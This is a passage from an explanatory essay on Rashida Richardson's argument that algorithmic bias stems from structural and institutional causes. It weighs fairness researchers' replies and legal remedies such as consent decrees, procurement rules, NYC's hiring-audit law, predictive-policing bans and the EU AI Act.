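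Developers can adjust v and c, within limits, by changing the model, but they cannot adjust p this way. It depends on the conditions people live in and, if reoffending is measured by new arrests, on how the police behave. Richardson locates the root cause in those conditions and in police behavior. A metric can reveal a difference in p, but equalizing the model's errors will not remove it.

### How fairness researchers answer

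In *A broader view of discrimination*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan agree with much of this. They advise using fairness metrics as diagnostics that prompt a search for deeper problems, and warn that treating a metric as a constraint assumes the only remedy is to redistribute decisions between groups. They don't discuss Richardson's essay, and the work by Abebe, Obermeyer and Mayson described below predates it, so all of these researchers address her general argument rather than her particular cases.

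Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also describe remedies that lie between adjusting a model and transforming society. In New York City, a clearer summons form and text-message reminders cut the share of people who missed court for low-level offenses from 41% to 26%. When mortgage lenders replaced loan officers' discretion with automated rules, approval rates for minority and low-income applicants rose by nearly 30%, and predictions of default became more accurate. Both changes helped people whom the old procedure had failed, though neither ended poverty or segregation. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, however, racial gaps grew among people with the same predicted risk, partly because judges overrode the recommendations more often for Black defendants. That result fits Richardson's view that an institution can defeat a technical remedy.

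Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that the debate over whether algorithms can be made fair is misguided because an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship to what happens to people. Ben Green, whose earlier work Richardson cites, similarly asks data scientists in his 2026 book to judge systems by their real-world effects. On this view, the Boston plan should be judged by which schools children attended and how long their trips took.

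*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), by Rediet Abebe and colleagues, defends a more limited role for computing. It argues that computing can measure a social problem, force officials to state their goals precisely, show the limits of technical solutions and draw public attention to an old injustice. None of these cures the injustice. Richardson could accept all of this, and the finding that no algorithm could deliver what Boston promised is a good example of computing showing those limits.

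The strongest evidence that a technical change can do more comes from health care. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that selected patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. In a national dataset of 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer had the same model predict a combination of health and cost instead, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

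With this change, engineers revised the problem formulation, which Richardson considers a source of bias, without reforming the health system. The change did not make hospitals spend equally on Black and white patients, and the 84% figure measures who would be selected, not whether anyone became healthier. Even so, it could direct care to people who needed it. It worked because the researchers had information about illness that did not depend on spending. Developers of police software usually have no comparable record of who committed crimes. The success of a technical remedy may therefore depend less on how deep the root cause is than on whether someone has measured the outcome independently of the institution at fault.

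Sandra Mayson, a law professor, argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that the difficulty lies in prediction itself, because any forecast is based on the past and so will carry old inequalities forward in an unequal society. This applies to a judge's intuition as much as to software, and she warns that rejecting algorithms may only return the decision to people who make the same kind of prediction less openly. Her warning is also relevant to policing, since the human analysts in the Los Angeles trial used the same police department records as the algorithm.

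Mayson argues that institutions should reconsider how they respond to a prediction, for instance by offering support to people at high risk instead of detaining them. She and Megan Stevenson later asked survey respondents to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of various crimes. They concluded from the answers in 2021 that the danger a defendant poses almost never justifies detention before trial. If they are right, equalizing a risk score's errors would not make the score an acceptable way to decide whom to jail.

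## The legal, political and structural remedies she proposes

Richardson's remedies range from one clause in a police settlement to the dismantling of segregation. Courts and city governments could carry out the narrower ones with powers they already have.

### Barring the data and refusing the system

A consent decree is a court-supervised agreement that requires an institution, here a police department, to reform. Most of the places that Richardson and her colleagues studied changed how police collected and reviewed data, but none of the agreements restricted the use of records made during the police misconduct. The researchers want future agreements to include such restrictions.

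A decree could specify the years and types of records that the department may not give to a forecasting company. Nobody would have to sort accurate records from false ones, and a judge could punish a breach. The department would still have to keep the records, because someone convicted on planted evidence may need them to clear their name.

Data sharing makes such a clause easy to get around. Records from the Maricopa County sheriff's period of misconduct are on AZ Link, a regional platform that the Mesa police also use. A decree binds only the parties to the case, so Mesa could keep passing those records to a vendor unless the sheriff had to withdraw them. The clause would also not cover departments that no one has investigated.

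Richardson and her co-authors also call for giving the public ways to "know, assess, and reject" predictive systems. New Orleans canceled its Palantir contract in 2018 after a backlash over the deal's secrecy. The following year, Los Angeles police dropped some of their data programs after criticism, according to the AI Now Institute's *LAPD to scrap some crime data programs after criticism*. Police in both cities had used the software for years before the public could object.

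New York City appointed a task force to study its automated decision systems but gave no one the power to reject them. Outside groups criticized the task force's work in *Confronting Black Boxes*, a report edited by Richardson (2019). According to Human Rights Watch (2019), the report proposed audits of each agency's systems and much stronger oversight than the city had adopted, since the city's oversight exempted police investigative tools. The mayor's office also created the post of algorithms officer, which Richardson dismissed in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) as an effort "to seem like they did something".

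### Rules for buying software

Agencies buy much of their software, so a city can set conditions before anyone installs it. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that Richardson urged New York to use its purchasing power as leverage. *Best Practices for Government Procurement of Data-Driven Technologies* (Richardson, 2021) gives officials guidance they can follow without new legislation.

Before an agency asks for bids, its staff should write down what problem needs a technological solution, according to the guidance. Richardson says people often fail to ask this when a vendor has already pitched a product. An agency that is unsure can request information or run a trial instead of committing to a purchase. Before signing, officials should find out who will own the data, whether the vendor can reuse it commercially and who is responsible if the system fails. If no one has audited the product, she suggests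 writing a right to audit into the contract.

She also tells officials to ask why a location-based product will cover only part of a city. In Chicago, this would have made the police explain in writing why they chose certain districts for their 2017 pilot. Their reason was high gun violence, but the guidance includes no standard for when a reason is too weak to justify buying the product.

Officials may also be unable to judge the answers they get. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) looks at the detailed checklists used in Canada and Brazil and concludes that governments lack the AI experts to complete the technical parts. This shortage is more of a problem for Richardson's questions about whether a dataset is valid than for those about ownership and liability.

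### Databases that make people suspects

Rules about predictive policing may not cover older technology with similar functions. In *Suspect Development Systems* (2022), Richardson and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute examine criminal intelligence databases in India, the United Kingdom and the United States. In October 2020, police in Phoenix arrested demonstrators and added them to Arizona's gang database as members of a gang that police and prosecutors had invented and named after a protest chant. Chicago's police abandoned their Strategic Subject List under public criticism, then announced a revamped gang database, which drew little protest.

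Richardson and Kak define a suspect development system as information technology that governments or companies use to manage a vague social risk, such as violence or corruption, and that exposes particular people to suspicion and harsher treatment. Leaving people out of a database can also harm them. An economist they cite estimated in 2017 that over 10% of cardholders in the Indian district of Ranchi could not buy their monthly food rations under Aadhaar, the national identity system.

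They propose examining the technical, legal, organizational, social and political-economic features of such systems. HART, a biometric database that the US Department of Homeland Security was developing, shows why the organizational features matter. Each agency that supplies records decides when to correct them, and the office that runs the database has no duty to make sure they are corrected. Testing only the accuracy of the face matching would not reveal this.

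In the summary of *Databasing Marginality & Enforcing Discipline*, Richardson and Kak say that it is hard to expose structural inequities through impact assessments and audits. Their framework broadens the inquiry, but it consists of questions and sets no standard that a database could fail. They also warn that disclosure alone doesn't prevent harm, and suggest reforming the underlying social policies alongside a system or instead of it.

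### Procedure and transformative justice

Much of what Richardson proposes is procedural, yet in the segregation essay she complains that most legal proposals on algorithms are "primarily procedural" and ignore legal institutions' role in causing the harm. Her examples include articles that propose giving people due process, such as a chance to contest an automated decision.

The "crimes against nature" convictions in New Orleans illustrate her point, because a hearing could confirm that a record was accurate without questioning the statute or how the police enforced it.

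Her reliance on law is partly consistent with this complaint. A ban on using tainted records is more than procedure, because it stops the police from using those records no matter what paperwork they complete. But the purchasing guidance and the New York audits are open to her criticism. Jessica Eaglin, a law professor, goes further in *Racializing Algorithms* (2023), arguing that even a legal ban on a tool can help legitimize racial hierarchy if nobody questions how the law itself produces that hierarchy.

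Richardson proposes transformative justice to address the limits of procedure. She contrasts it with restorative justice, which seeks to restore conditions to what they were before a harm. Both include victims and other community members, but transformative justice aims to identify who created the conditions that made the harm possible and to change those conditions. Richardson wants people whom developers usually exclude to help decide what problem a technology should solve.

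In Boston, this might have meant that families in Roxbury and Mattapan helped set the goal before anyone designed an algorithm. They might have asked the district to improve nearby schools first. But Richardson does not say who would choose the participants, what power they would have or who would pay for what they decided.

She also does not explain what should happen when affected people disagree. She cites James Forman Jr.'s *Locking Up Our Own* (2017) on the choice of punishment over social investment. Forman describes Black residents and officials in Washington, D.C., many of whom wanted tougher policing as well as better jobs and schools. They got the policing, but much less help with jobs and schools. Including such residents in decisions about police software might therefore lead to more police software, at least if no one offers them an alternative.

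### A law built on a metric

New York City's Local Law 144 is a test case for procedural remedies. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate.

Suppose a tool advances 100 of 200 men (50%) and 60 of 200 women (30%). The women's impact ratio is 0.6. That is below 0.8, a common warning level in American employment law, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer can publish the ratio and keep using the tool, though it might face a lawsuit under other laws. The ratio also leaves out people who never applied and doesn't measure whether the tool's criteria are relevant to the job.

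Few employers have published even this much. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer that published nothing broke the law or was exempt.

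The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the department examined 32 companies, it found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

This record supports Richardson's doubts about procedural law. It is weaker evidence about audits, because so few employers published one. The city could define the covered tools more broadly, inspect employers without waiting for complaints and set a minimum ratio without addressing the causes of unequal hiring. No one has yet tested whether these changes would help applicants.

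### Bans and what they leave out

Some cities have banned predictive policing. Santa Cruz, California, one of the first cities to use PredPol, did so in June 2020, although its council can approve a system if peer-reviewed research supports it and it will not perpetuate bias. New Orleans followed in December 2020 and Oakland in January 2021.

Under a ban, residents don't have to argue over whether the data has been cleaned well enough. But a ban needs enforcement as much as an audit law does. The New Orleans ordinance also banned facial recognition, but in 2022 the council allowed it again for investigating specific violent crimes. In May 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that the city's police had received live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras for two years, despite those limits. A feedback loop can also continue without predictive software if police keep using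 ordinary crime maps.

The European Union's AI Act has a narrower ban, which took effect in February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The European Commission's guidelines generally leave place-based forecasts outside the ban. The Act classes some other police tools as high-risk and sets requirements for them, but those requirements do not yet apply.

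Richardson's work on dirty data is most relevant to the Act's exception for objective facts. A false arrest report looks like a verifiable fact until someone investigates the officer who wrote it, so the Act's ban protects people from predictions based on personality better than from predictions based on bad police records.

### Federal powers since 2025

Richardson's legal remedies also depend on a government willing to use them. In 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions limited consent decrees by requiring approval from senior political appointees and evidence of more than unconstitutional conduct. Richardson and colleagues warned that abusive departments might go unchecked as a result. The Biden administration withdrew the policy in 2021.

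In May 2025, the Justice Department moved to drop proposed decrees with Minneapolis and Louisville. It also closed investigations of other police forces, including Phoenix's, and retracted its findings that they had violated the Constitution. A judge dismissed the Minneapolis case that month.

This affects the evidence as well as the remedy, because the 2019 study relied on such investigations. Fewer investigations will mean fewer periods of proven misconduct whose data a court could bar.

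In late 2025, judges ended the long-running decrees in Seattle and New Orleans for a different reason: they found that the police departments had carried out the required reforms. States can also secure oversight. The Illinois attorney general obtained Chicago's decree, and Minneapolis has a separate agreement with Minnesota's human rights department. States could add a clause on tainted data to such agreements, but only where state officials want one.

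The federal government is also doing less to combat disparate impact, which occurs when a practice burdens one group more than others, whatever the intent. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. In December, the Justice Department repealed its rules against unjustified disparate impact by organizations that receive its grants, including many police departments. Residents cannot bring these cases themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals could not sue under such rules.

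Employment law is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute. Workers can still sue over a hiring tool, even though the federal employment commission decided in September 2025 to close its pending complaints of this kind. But someone who challenges a police forecast as racial discrimination under the Constitution must usually prove intent, which is hard when the bias lies in old records.

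### Objections and her replies

Structural change is slow, and software can harm people in the meantime. Richardson responds that transformative justice includes technical work, so nobody has to wait for desegregation before correcting a system. Agencies could also use her purchasing guidance right away. But she gives no rule for dividing money or effort between technical fixes and structural change.

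She concedes that her proposal "may seem idealistic or even heterodox", but considers it necessary because the people who dominate technology and its regulation share blind spots. This argument supports involving other people but does not show that transformative justice would work, and she leaves the details to "future scholarship".

That fuller account does not seem to have appeared by August 2023. Her curriculum vitae, Richardson (2023), lists no separate work on transformative justice. The closest publication is a 2022 magazine piece with Eric Corbett that has nearly the same title as the essay. She still held the underlying view in 2023, when she told Reuters in an interview that problems of access to justice are about "deeper structural inequities, not access to technology" (quoted in Northeastern University School of Law's *Artificial Intelligence Poised To Hinder, Not Help, Access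 to Justice*).

Mayson's warning that rejecting a tool may only hand the decision back to people is harder to answer. The law professor Huq (2019) proposes judging algorithmic coercion by the net burden it places on a racial minority. On that test, a biased tool could be acceptable if it did less harm than what it replaced. Richardson would widen the comparison to include social investment and other responses. That is reasonable when a city has money to spend on them, but a judge deciding bail can't fund housing.

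In 2020, Californians voted on whether to keep a law, passed by the legislature, that would replace cash bail with risk assessments. The ballot had no option for people who opposed both. Voters rejected the law by about 56% to 44%, so California kept cash bail. In *Suspect Development Systems*, Richardson and Kak criticize how risk assessments had become the standard alternative to bail, and note that only one tool met the law's validation requirements.
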